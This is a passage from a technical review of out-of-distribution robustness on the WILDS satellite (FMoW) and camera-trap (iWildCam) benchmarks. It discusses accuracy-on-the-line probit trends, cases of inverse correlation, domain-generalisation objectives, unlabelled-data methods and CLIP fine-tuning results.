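Koh and colleagues suggest that label shift, here a different mix of land uses, explains part of the drop in accuracy in Africa. The African images show far fewer recreational facilities and far more single-unit homes than images from the rest of the world. A model that has learned how common each category is elsewhere will guess wrongly more often in Africa.

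But a constant difference between Africa and the rest of the world can't explain why the model did well on the early African images. The mix of categories within Africa would have to change between the two periods, towards those the model recognises less well.

Koh and colleagues found no similarly large change in the worldwide mix of categories between the years before and after 2013, but Africa supplies so few images that a large change there would hardly show in the world total. Someone could use the existing data to test whether the mix explains the fall in Africa, by calculating the African accuracy for each category and averaging the results with the same weights in both periods. If most of the fall disappeared, the mix of categories would be the main cause.

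**New satellites.** The WorldView-3 satellite began supplying images in 2014, after the training period, and a new sensor can change the colours and sharpness of images. Of the four explanations, this one has the most evidence against it. Koh and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in accuracy when the satellite arrived and found a gradual decline instead. A new sensor should also affect every region it photographs, but accuracy in Europe and Asia fell by only about 3 points. WorldView-3 could still matter if it supplied an unusually large share of the African images, though that would be a strange coincidence.

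Koh and colleagues also hypothesize that Africa may have changed more than other regions between 2002 and 2018, and that its buildings and infrastructure may be less like those of the regions with plenty of data. New roads, roofs and housing estates could make later images look unlike those in the training set.

Growth alone seems unlikely to explain such a large fall, because most buildings standing in 2012 were still there in 2017. One could test this with the dataset, because many sites appear in several years and the ID and OOD tests can share sites. If the model classifies an African school correctly in 2010 but misclassifies it in 2017, something about the place or the image has changed. If it does equally well in both years, the fall must come from sites that appear only in the later images.

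### Which countries resemble each other

The idea that Oceania resembles the data-rich regions, while Africa does not, depends on a measure of similarity. Zhang and colleagues propose one for their tests of transfer between countries. In these tests, they express the accuracy lost by using a foreign model as a percentage of the accuracy of the country's own model. If a country's own model is 60% accurate and a foreign model is 36% accurate there, the loss is 40%.

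Their measure uses optimal transport, a way of calculating how much work it takes to turn one collection of points into another. Picture the images from one country as heaps of sand and the images from another as holes to fill. Let *c*<sub>ij</sub> be the difference between image *i* in the first country and image *j* in the second, and let *π*<sub>ij</sub> be the amount of sand that goes from *i* to *j*. The distance between the two countries is the cost of the cheapest plan that empties every heap and fills every hole:

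$$\text{distance} = \min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

The result depends on how one defines the difference between two images, and Zhang and colleagues compared several definitions. The table gives the absolute value of the rank correlation between each distance and the loss of accuracy. A value of 1 would mean that the distance ranks all pairs of countries in exactly the order of their accuracy loss.

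| What the distance compares | Rank correlation with the loss |
|---|---|
| Location codes from GeoCLIP | 0.65 |
| Location codes from SatCLIP | 0.49 |
| Features of the satellite images | 0.46 |
| Distance on the globe | 0.24 |

GeoCLIP and SatCLIP are pretrained models that turn a latitude and longitude into a list of numbers describing the place. GeoCLIP learned from ordinary photos posted on Flickr, and SatCLIP from satellite images. Distance on the globe predicts the loss of accuracy poorly, so a nearby country may not be a good source of training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GeoCLIP does better because its numbers reflect human and environmental patterns.

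This fits the conjecture about Oceania. For a separate dataset of Flickr photos, their maps show that a model trained in the United States should transfer well to Canada and Australia, among other countries. But the evidence is a correlation, and even the best measure explains less than half of the variation in the loss. The team also chose countries with plenty of images in most categories, which excludes many of the places where the problem seen in Africa is likely to be worst.

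Because they ignored the dates of the images, their results can't explain why accuracy in Africa fell sharply only after 2012. The same method could help if someone used it to compare the early African images with the later ones. If the distance between early and later images were much larger in Africa than in Europe over the same years, that would mean the African images had changed more. Comparing only sites photographed in both periods would then show whether the places had changed or the later images came from different places.

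## Whether in-distribution scores predict out-of-distribution scores

A team choosing between models usually has no labelled photos from the cameras it will install next year. It can compare them only on familiar data, so it needs to know whether the model with the best ID score is also likely to have the best OOD score.

Older theory is little help because it only limits the difference between the two accuracies to some measure of the distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 60% ID accuracy could score anywhere from 30% to 90% on the new data.

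For *Accuracy on the Line*, researchers trained over 3,000 models on CIFAR-10 and three WILDS datasets, including 592 on FMoW-WILDS and 197 on iWildCam-WILDS, and plotted each model's OOD score against its ID score. The points lie very close to a straight line for satellite images and follow a line more loosely for camera traps.

### The probit scale

The points fall closest to a straight line on a scale that stretches both ends of the accuracy range. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes only a fiftieth of them, but the two steps are the same size on an ordinary percentage scale. The researchers therefore applied the probit transform, written Φ<sup>−1</sup>, to both scores.

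The function Φ(*z*) gives the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below *z*. The probit transform runs this backwards, from a probability to *z*. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, 97.7% into about 2 and 16% into about −1. A linear trend on this scale has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

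where *a* is the slope and *b* the offset.

Suppose the slope is 0.7 and the offset is 0. An ID accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, so the predicted OOD accuracy is Φ(0.90), or about 81.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other models.

| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 |
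| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 |

The gap between ID and OOD accuracy first widens and then narrows, although all five models lie on the same line. A change in the gap therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become more or less robust. Gains in ID accuracy also carry over only partly to OOD data. As ID accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the ID error rate falls to a tenth of its initial value, while the OOD error rate falls to a little over a quarter, from 18.5% to 5.2%.

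### How closely the two tasks follow a line

The usual measure of fit is *R*², the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for. The square root of 1 − *R*² gives the typical distance of the points from the line, as a fraction of the spread of the OOD scores.

| Task and models | Number of models | *R*² | Scatter around the line, relative to the spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
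| FMoW | 162 | 0.984 | 13% |
| iWildCam, pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 | 34% |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 | 68% |

The FMoW models include random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers as well as neural networks. *R*² exceeded 0.98 for average and worst-region accuracy, on both the 2013–2015 validation images and the later test images. The researchers also varied the settings of three kinds of model, cut the training set to as few as 1,000 images, and scored a neural network after each of its 70 passes through the data. These changes moved models along the line but not away from it, with *R*² above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for worst-region accuracy.

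An *R*² this high partly reflects how different the models are. The comparison excludes only models with an accuracy below 10%, so it still includes some very weak ones. If the OOD scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, an *R*² of 0.984 would still leave a typical model about 2.5 points from the line at accuracies near 50%. The line is easily precise enough to distinguish a random forest from a modern network, but not to show which of two good networks is better OOD when their ID scores differ by half a point.

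The fit on iWildCam may be looser because macro F1 has a large measurement error, or because the underlying relationship really is looser. When the researchers set the penalty on large weights to zero, the error bars of nearly every model crossed the fitted line, so noise alone could explain the scatter. Noise may weaken the fit especially for models trained from scratch if their true scores are close together.

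The other is that the test photos resemble one another. In a simulation with photos of cats and aeroplanes, *Accuracy on the Line* built test sets of 10,000 images by altering copies of a smaller number of originals. *R*² was 0.66 with very few originals and rose to 0.94 with many more. The iWildCam test set also has fewer independent examples than photos, because it contains many bursts and comes from only 48 cameras.

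### Why a predictable drop can still be large

*R*² measures how tightly the points cluster around a line, but the line's slope and offset determine how far accuracy falls. On FMoW, ID accuracy predicts worst-region accuracy with an *R*² above 0.98, yet the standard model's accuracy is more than 27 points lower on the later images from Africa than on the whole ID test.

A team also doesn't know the slope and offset of the line for its own new cameras. To fit the line, it would need to score several models on labelled OOD data. Without such data, it can still rank models by their in-distribution scores if it has reason to expect the trend to hold, but it can't tell from the trend alone whether the best model will score 80% or 40% on the new cameras.

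The ID score is slightly worse than a score from unfamiliar sources even for ranking models, but choosing by it lowered the performance of Koh and colleagues' standard models by only about one point on either task.

### Effective robustness

A new training method can raise OOD accuracy simply by producing a better model overall. To separate this from a specific gain in robustness, researchers use Taori and colleagues' measure of effective robustness, which on such a graph is the vertical distance between a model and the line:

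$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} - \Phi\!\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b\right)$$

The line used to measure effective robustness must be fitted to ordinary models trained only on the task's own data. If the line has a slope of 0.7 and no offset on probit-scaled axes, a model that scores 90% on familiar data and 84% on new data has an effective robustness of 2.5 points, because the line predicts 81.5%. A model that scores 95% and 87.5% has none, although it scores higher on both tests. *Accuracy on the Line* therefore recommends that developers plot a new method against existing models.

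A model can also gain effective robustness without being any better. Suppose a task has two classes, and a developer replaces half the answers of the model that scores 90% ID and 81.5% OOD with coin flips. Its ID accuracy falls to 70% and its OOD accuracy to 65.8%. The line predicts only 64.3% OOD for a model with 70% ID accuracy, so the degraded model has gained 1.4 points of effective robustness. This happens because mixing in random answers moves a model along a path that is straight in ordinary percentages but curved on the probit scale.

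### A model that produces a straight line

*Accuracy on the Line* gives a simplified mathematical model in which such a line must appear. There are two equally common classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, and each image is a list of *d* numbers, **x**. Each class's images form a round cloud centred on *y***μ**, with standard deviation *σ* in every direction.

A linear classifier multiplies the numbers in **x** by a list of weights **θ**, adds up the results and answers 1 if the total is positive. For images of class 1, this total follows a normal distribution with mean **θ**<sup>⊤</sup>**μ** and standard deviation ‖**θ**‖*σ*, where ‖**θ**‖ is the length of **θ**. The accuracy is the probability that the total is positive, and by symmetry it is the same for the other class:

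$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert\sigma}\right)$$

The probit of the accuracy is therefore the signal-to-noise ratio inside the brackets, which is why the probit scale suits the problem.

The distribution shift then changes the clouds in three ways. It multiplies the distance of their centres from zero by *α*, moves the centres by an amount *β* in a random direction **Δ** of length one, and multiplies the standard deviation by *γ*:

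$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

Putting the new values into the formula for accuracy gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope *α*/*γ*. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. The weights come only from the training data, so they have no connection with **Δ**, and two unconnected directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The second term is then nearly zero. The theorem makes this exact: with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

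$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

If *α* = 0.7, *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = *σ* = 1, the slope is 0.7, as in the table above. At 95% probability, the bound then puts the OOD accuracy of a model with 90% ID accuracy within about 3.6 points of the predicted 81.5% in 100 dimensions, and within about 0.1 points in 100,000 dimensions. In the researchers' simulation with 100,000 dimensions, nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

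In this model, the shift brings the classes closer together (*α* below 1) or makes the images noisier (*γ* above 1), and every classifier loses the same fraction of its signal-to-noise ratio. Real photos don't form two round clouds, so the theorem shows how a line can arise but not that it arises this way in FMoW or iWildCam.

The model predicts that the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores should break down if the shift changes the shape of the noise and not just its size. The researchers tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 photos in two ways. With equal noise in every direction, *R*² was 0.44. With noise that varied in the same pattern as the photos, it was 0.93, as the model predicts.

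### Pretraining and the two lines

ImageNet pretraining raises both ID and OOD scores on both tasks. On FMoW, pretrained models and models trained from scratch follow the same line relating ID to OOD scores, with the pretrained models further along it. On iWildCam, the pretrained models follow a different line, so two models with equal ID scores can have different expected OOD scores if only one was pretrained.

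The theorem is consistent with both results. It requires the classifier's weights to be independent of the direction of the shift, but pretraining images may contain information about that direction. In a simulation, the researchers added 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled the shifted data. OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell. The models trained with 50 extra examples lay roughly on one line, and those trained with 100 lay roughly on another.

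For the real tasks, *Accuracy on the Line* conjectures that the difference lies in viewpoint. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, while each camera trap has a single fixed view, so pretraining may teach a network to recognise an animal from angles that the training cameras never had. Satellite images are always taken from above, so a network gains little from having seen objects from other angles. The paper names lighting, pose and background as other candidates. It does not test the viewpoint conjecture. A test would require pretraining networks on sets of photos that differ only in their range of viewpoints.

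Results with CLIP fit the idea that pretraining helps when its images resemble the new data. The researchers trained only a final layer on CLIP's fixed features. These models lay above the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution scores on CIFAR-10 but did not deviate significantly from it on FMoW, possibly because the web images CLIP learned from include few satellite views.

Like pretraining, a penalty on large weights shifts the iWildCam line. Fine-tuned models with the penalty tended to lie above the line for models without it. But the models with the best scores on both familiar and new cameras had no penalty, so someone choosing by effective robustness would have passed over them.

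### Cases where a better ID score goes with a worse OOD score

The two scores need not rise together. A model that relies more on misleading backgrounds may do better at the training cameras and worse elsewhere. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) prove in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that, for a simple linear model, adding such a misleading feature lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on new data, provided the feature changes enough between the two.

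They also found inverse correlations in practice, mainly in Camelyon17, the WILDS tumour task. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and retrained the last layer of each many times. For most of the networks, the retrained versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have slightly lower OOD accuracy. The pattern became obvious when they used a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features, because it produced a much wider range of models.

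Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns by sampling too narrow a range of models. When they kept only classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten groups on one graph, the inverse trend was no longer visible and the points formed a vertical band. *Accuracy on the Line* had itself found no linear trend on Camelyon17, where models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%.

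They tested five datasets besides Camelyon17, but not iWildCam or FMoW. They report inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of the five. These four cover the subjects of scientific papers, birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, toxic internet comments and yearbook portraits. In the fifth, on hospital readmissions, the two scores mostly rose together.

Their criticism of narrow sampling applies only partly to FMoW. *Accuracy on the Line* scored a network after every pass through the data, which should have exposed any inverse trend within the training run, and its scores stayed on the linear trend throughout. But nobody in either study trained deliberately diverse classifiers on FMoW or iWildCam, so a trade-off among more unusual models remains possible.

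The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. One objection in the reviewers' questions printed with *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* is that the work on positive correlations never claimed they hold for all datasets. The reply accepts this, but objects that later studies assume the correlation and discard every model without a top ID score, so they cannot discover that a discarded model was better on new data. *Accuracy on the Line* itself says that researchers should not work only on ID performance.

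### Breaking the line on satellite images

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced an inverse correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on FMoW images by changing the training data. They used FMoW-CS, a 30-category variant built with a correlation between region and label. Most airport images, for instance, might come from one region, so a model could use the region's appearance as a shortcut. They also corrupted each training label with probability one half, fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet-pretrained networks, and tested them on the original WILDS test images.

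| Training labels | Does the network fit every training label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Half corrupted | Yes | Negative |
| Half corrupted | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |
| Clean | Yes | Positive |

The planted correlation therefore reversed the trend only when the networks also memorised the wrong labels. To memorise them, a network must pick out each mislabelled image by details unrelated to land use, and its answers then change when those details change. Stopping training early or using a smaller network prevents some of this memorising.

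Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier that uses *n* irrelevant features, when the shift changes only features of this kind. Under certain conditions, an image that the classifier placed in the positive class becomes misclassified with probability at least 1 − *e*<sup>−Γ</sup>, where

$$\Gamma = \frac{n\left(\tau\gamma - C/n\right)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}$$

Here *τ* and *M* are the smallest and largest weights on the irrelevant features, *γ* measures how strongly the shift pushes these features against the classifier's answer, *σ* is the random variation in the shift, and *C* is the classifier's largest margin of confidence before the shift. (*γ* and *σ* have different meanings in the Gaussian model.) If *τ*, *M* and *σ* are all 1, *γ* is 0.2 and *C* is 5, the OOD error rate is at least 22% with 50 irrelevant features and at least 95% with 200. More training data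 can increase OOD error, because a larger set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the team's linear simulations with noisy labels, adding data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

The ordinary FMoW training set has both conditions in milder form. Some categories cluster in certain regions, as barns do in Europe, and some labels are wrong. But the experiment's label error rate of one half is extreme, and the 162 ordinary models show no sign of a reversal. The result is mainly a concern for teams that train large networks to fit cheap, unreliable labels exactly.

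### Whether a benchmark with a line can detect shortcuts

Another objection concerns the benchmarks themselves. If models that rely on shortcuts do better on familiar data and worse on new data, scores on the two shouldn't have a strong positive correlation in a test that can expose those shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude that most popular benchmarks are unsuitable for judging methods that aim to remove shortcuts. A later version of the paper's abstract attributes the strong results of ordinary training to test data in which the shortcuts do no harm. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen describes a tendency in the field to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

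The camera-trap task doesn't fit this argument neatly. Gao and colleagues' pasting experiment gave good evidence that the standard model relies on backgrounds in a way that hurts its performance, yet ID and OOD scores are positively correlated on this dataset. Both can be true if all ordinary models rely on backgrounds to a similar degree. Their ID scores would then differ mostly because some recognise animals better, which helps both ID and OOD. A linear trend between ID and OOD scores therefore doesn't rule out harmful shortcuts, and a method that removes one can still score better on a benchmark with such a trend. But comparing ordinary models with each other will reveal little about shortcuts they all share.

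The trend across a whole test set can also reverse on some of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such images in several datasets, including Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photos from the American Southwest. They trained 2,980 models on three camera locations and tested them on a fourth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89 over all 6,122 test photos, but −0.77 on a selected set of 1,000.

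Their method gives every test photo an adjustable weight and changes the weights step by step to make the correlation as negative as possible, while keeping the number of selected photos near a target. Such a search could find chance patterns, so they chose the photos with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. They also tried simpler selections. Random sets of photos kept the strong positive correlation, and the photos that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one, so difficult photos or bad labels alone don't explain the reversal.

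The selected photos tended to show partly hidden bobcats or infrared scenes, while those left out looked more like the training data, with bobcats centered in daylight. A project whose cameras work mostly at night might do worse by choosing the model with the best in-distribution score. But because the search selects photos that reverse the trend, it doesn't show how often photos from a whole new camera would reverse it.

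Salaudeen and colleagues did not test iWildCam-WILDS or FMoW-WILDS. For FMoW, however, the worst-region score provides one check on a meaningful subset. The worst region is usually Africa, which accounts for only a small share of the test images, and models with higher ID accuracy also do better there. They could still do worse on some smaller group of images, such as one category in one country.

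### ImageNet accuracy as a predictor

Developers often choose a pretrained network by its accuracy on ImageNet, which is not an in-distribution score for either task. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested how well this works in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* by fine-tuning 19 kinds of network, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six practical datasets. They tuned the training settings carefully for each.

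On the camera-trap photos from the American Southwest, networks that scored higher on ImageNet did better overall. Among those above 70% on ImageNet, however, ten more points on ImageNet went with only about one more point on the camera traps (a slope of 0.11), and the correlation was weak, at 0.17. On EuroSAT, a ten-class satellite dataset, the slope was 0.00. A flat line can also mean that a task is too easy to separate good networks, so the team chose several of its datasets from competitions with strong published results to compare against.

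Fang and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict *Accuracy on the Line*, which compares two scores from the same trained model doing the same task on different data. In their own study, the first score is for recognising everyday objects, and they then train the network further for a task with other classes. They also tested the camera-trap models only at locations that appeared in training, so their slope describes progress at familiar cameras, and an ImageNet score could be more or less informative about new ones.

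## What training methods and pretrained models have gained

Larger pretrained models have raised OOD scores on the two tasks more than extra unlabelled images or training objectives that use the domain labels. Most of these objectives have done no better than ordinary training (ERM), but a method that also gives the model the coordinates of each satellite image has greatly improved accuracy in the worst region.

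### Three objectives that use domain labels

ERM treats all training images alike, whichever camera or region they came from. Koh and colleagues compared it with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, which use the domain labels. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. To state the three methods' objectives, let *R*<sub>d</sub> be the average loss on the training images from domain *d*, *R* the average over all domains, and *λ* the strength of a penalty.

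CORAL (correlation alignment) penalises differences between domains in a network's features, the numbers in its last layer from which it calculates the answer:

$$\min\; R + \lambda \sum_{d<d'}\left(\lVert m_d-m_{d'}\rVert^2+\lVert C_d-C_{d'}\rVert^2\right)$$

Here *m*<sub>d</sub> is the mean of the features in domain *d*, and *C*<sub>d</sub> is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. If a feature is high in every photo from a shady camera and low in every photo from a sunny one, the penalty makes the network less likely to produce it.

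Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows the features to differ between domains, but requires a single final classifier *w* to be the best possible one in every domain:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\; \sum_d R_d(w,\varphi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_d(\cdot,\varphi) \text{ for every } d$$

where *φ* is the part of the network that computes the features. Suppose one infrared camera photographs mostly ocelots at night, and another photographs mostly deer. The best classifier for one camera would treat a grey image as evidence for ocelots, and the best classifier for the other would treat it as evidence for deer. No single classifier can be best at both, so IRM discourages the network from using greyness. In practice the training program replaces the strict condition with a penalty. It measures how steeply each domain's loss would change if someone adjusted *w*, and penalises the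 square of this slope, which is zero when *w* is already the best classifier for that domain.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss in whichever training domain currently has the highest:

$$\min\; \max_d\; R_d$$

The program keeps a weight for each domain and raises it while that domain's loss is high, so training concentrates on the domains where the model does worst.

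### Results in 2021

The table gives macro F1 for iWildCam and worst-region accuracy for FMoW, in per cent, with the standard deviation between training runs in brackets.

| Method | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | iWildCam gap in points | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 16.0 | 32.3 (1.3) |
| CORAL | 43.5 (3.5) | 32.8 (0.1) | 10.7 | 31.7 (1.2) |
| IRM | 22.4 (7.7) | 15.1 (4.9) | 7.3 | 30.0 (1.4) |
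| Group DRO | 37.5 (1.7) | 23.9 (2.1) | 13.6 | 30.8 (0.8) |

On FMoW, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all scored slightly below ERM, by margins not much larger than the variation between runs. On iWildCam, IRM and Group DRO did much worse than ERM, and CORAL scored 1.8 points higher than ERM.

CORAL's advantage is doubtful. It scored 37.0 on the OOD validation cameras and ERM scored 37.4, so CORAL leads on only one of the two sets of new cameras. Its ID-OOD gap on the test sets is 5.3 points smaller than ERM's, but 3.5 of those points come from a lower ID score.

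IRM and Group DRO narrowed the gap between ID and OOD scores only because their ID scores fell further than their OOD scores. At new cameras, Group DRO's accuracy was about the same as ERM's (72.7% versus 71.6%), but its macro F1 was 7.1 points lower, so it must have done worse mainly on the less common species.

### Why the methods may have failed

Koh and colleagues point out that the methods were mostly designed for other problems. CORAL was meant for domain adaptation, in which the developer has unlabelled images from the test domains, and Group DRO for subpopulation shift. Group DRO did help on CivilComments, a WILDS dataset for detecting toxic online comments, where it raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 56.0% to 70.0%. That group is a minority in the training data, so giving it extra weight helps directly.

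FMoW also has one region where models are least accurate, but the training data give little indication that it will be Africa. The standard model does well on early African images, so Group DRO would probably put extra weight on Europe or Asia, which would do little to prevent the later drop in accuracy in Africa.

Making the features alike at every camera can reduce accuracy when the cameras photograph different mixes of animals. Suppose deer appear in 80% of the photos at one camera and 20% at another. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both, any classifier using them will label the same share of photos as deer at both, and whatever that share is, the error rates at the two cameras must add up to at least 60%. CORAL matches only means and covariances, and its penalty may be weak, so the real effect is milder. But the mix of species varies so much between iWildCam's cameras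 that some harm is likely.

The number and size of the domains also cause problems. Training processes images in small batches, and CORAL and IRM used eight images per domain by default, so each 16-photo iWildCam batch covered only two cameras. Eight photos give a very poor estimate of how a ResNet-50's 2,048 features vary together. The training program also sampled every domain equally often, so a camera with a handful of photos had as much influence on training as one with thousands.

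Koh and colleagues suspect a more specific fault in IRM. The usual program estimates the square of a camera's slope by splitting that camera's photos in a batch into two halves, calculating the slope on each half and multiplying the results. This works for large domains. But if a camera has only two photos, with slopes of 1 and −1, the true average slope is zero and the product is −1. The penalty then rewards the model for giving the two photos opposite slopes. They say this explanation needs further investigation. IRM also did badly on iWildCam in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, which used fewer training cameras, with a macro F1 of 6.2 compared with 11.2 for ERM.

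Tuning may also have affected the results. The team chose the learning rate and similar settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods, adjusting only the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties.

### What unlabelled images added

The second release of WILDS supplied unlabelled images for both tasks. The iWildCam images are 819,120 photos from 3,215 other WCS camera traps, none of them a test camera. For FMoW, the main experiments used 173,208 images from the test years. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* compares six ways of using unlabelled images.

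CORAL and DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks) are designed to make labelled and unlabelled images produce similar features. DANN trains a second classifier to tell the two kinds of image apart and penalises features that help it do so.

Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student use a model's own predictions as labels. Pseudo-Label updates these predictions with every batch. FixMatch trains the model to match its prediction for a lightly altered copy of an image when it sees a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student first fully trains a "teacher" model, uses it to label all the extra images, and then trains a "student" on both the original labels and the teacher's.

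SwAV first trains a network without labels. It sorts images into clusters and trains the network to put differently altered copies of the same image into the same cluster. The developer then fine-tunes the network on the labelled images.

All six methods used data augmentation: they trained on randomly altered copies of the images, for example with changed colours or a blanked-out square. The table therefore lists ERM with and without augmentation. The scores are macro F1 for iWildCam and worst-region accuracy for FMoW.

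| Method | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 46.7 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| ERM | 47.0 | 32.2 | 60.6 | 34.8 |
| CORAL | 40.5 | 27.9 | 58.9 | 34.1 |
| DANN | 48.5 | 31.9 | 57.9 | 34.6 |
| Pseudo-Label | 47.3 | 30.3 | 60.9 | 33.7 |
| FixMatch | 46.3 | 31.0 | 58.6 | 32.1 |
| Noisy Student | 47.5 | 32.1 | 61.3 | 37.8 |
| SwAV | 47.3 | 29.0 | 61.8 | 36.3 |
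| ERM with true labels for the extra images | 54.6 | 44.0 | 65.4 | 58.7 |

On iWildCam, no method beat ERM with augmentation, even when given more than 800,000 extra photos. On FMoW, Noisy Student gained 3.0 points, about three times the standard error of the difference. SwAV gained 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

The team checked its code on a standard test in which a model trained on photographs must recognise sketches. Every method it tried there except CORAL beat ERM, so bugs probably don't explain the poor results on WILDS. For iWildCam, the team suggests that the unlabelled photos, which come from other cameras, may differ too much from the labelled ones. Earlier successes with FixMatch used labelled and unlabelled images from the same source. FixMatch also trains the model on its own predictions while it is still inaccurate, whereas Noisy Student uses predictions from a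 teacher model that has finished training. This may explain why only Noisy Student helped on FMoW.

Even a fully trained teacher is unreliable in Africa, the region that matters most. If it labels only about a third of the later African images correctly, the student will learn many of its mistakes.

The last row of the table shows results with the missing labels included in training. They raised worst-region accuracy on FMoW by 23.9 points, and Noisy Student had achieved an eighth of that gain without them. On iWildCam, the labels raised macro F1 by 11.8 points at new cameras and by 7.6 at familiar ones. The larger gain at new cameras fits Gao and colleagues' argument that a model needs photos from more cameras to stop relying on misleading backgrounds, although the additional labels also gave it many more examples of each species.

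### Larger pretrained models

Later work often replaces the ImageNet-pretrained networks of the 2021 baselines with CLIP, which learned from several hundred million images and captions from the web. CLIP consists of an image encoder *φ* and a text encoder *ψ*, both of which produce lists of numbers of the same length. It can classify an image *x* without further training by comparing it with a short text *t*<sub>c</sub> for each class, such as "a photo of an ocelot", and choosing the closest match:

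$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c\; \psi(t_c)^{\top}\varphi(x)$$

This zero-shot classifier does badly on both tasks. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* gives scores for CLIP's large version, ViT-L/14, before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The table compares these scores with the 2021 baselines.

| Model | iWildCam macro F1, ID | OOD | Gap | FMoW average accuracy, ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
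| 2021 baselines | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 59.7 | 53.0 | 6.7 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 11.8 | 12.1 | −0.3 | 27.1 | 28.1 | −0.9 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 53.9 | 45.4 | 8.5 | 73.3 | 66.3 | 7.0 |

As with FMoW, the paper's description of iWildCam conflicts with the official splits. It lists 323 training and 91 test locations, but WILDS has 243 and 48. If the 323 were all the locations in the WILDS dataset, the training set would have included the official test cameras. However, the paper's scores are similar to those of other large CLIP models on the official splits, such as Gao and colleagues' 43.5 on iWildCam and the 67.1% on FMoW in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, so the error may be only in the descriptions.

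On FMoW, fine-tuned CLIP raised both ID and OOD accuracy by more than 13 points over the baselines, so the gap between them stayed about the same. On iWildCam, it raised the score twice as much at new cameras as at familiar ones, which almost halved the gap. *Accuracy on the Line* had found the same difference between the tasks with ImageNet pretraining, which moved satellite models along the usual trend between ID and OOD performance and camera-trap models onto a different one.

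The gains can't all be attributed to CLIP's pretraining, because ViT-L/14 is also far larger than the 2021 networks. Separating the effects of size and pretraining data would require a network of the same size with different pretraining.

The larger model also did little to narrow the gap between the worst region and the average. In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, the fine-tuned CLIP model's accuracy in the worst region was 19.5 points below its average, compared with 20.7 points for the 2021 baseline.

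The zero-shot scores also suggest that the gap between ID and OOD scores after fine-tuning arises mainly because the OOD images are unfamiliar, rather than because they are harder. Without training on the labelled images of either dataset, CLIP did about as well on the OOD test as on the ID test. On FMoW, all four CLIP networks in the study scored slightly higher on the OOD images. However, zero-shot CLIP is a weak model, and its scores may not reflect differences in difficulty that matter for a better one.

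### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

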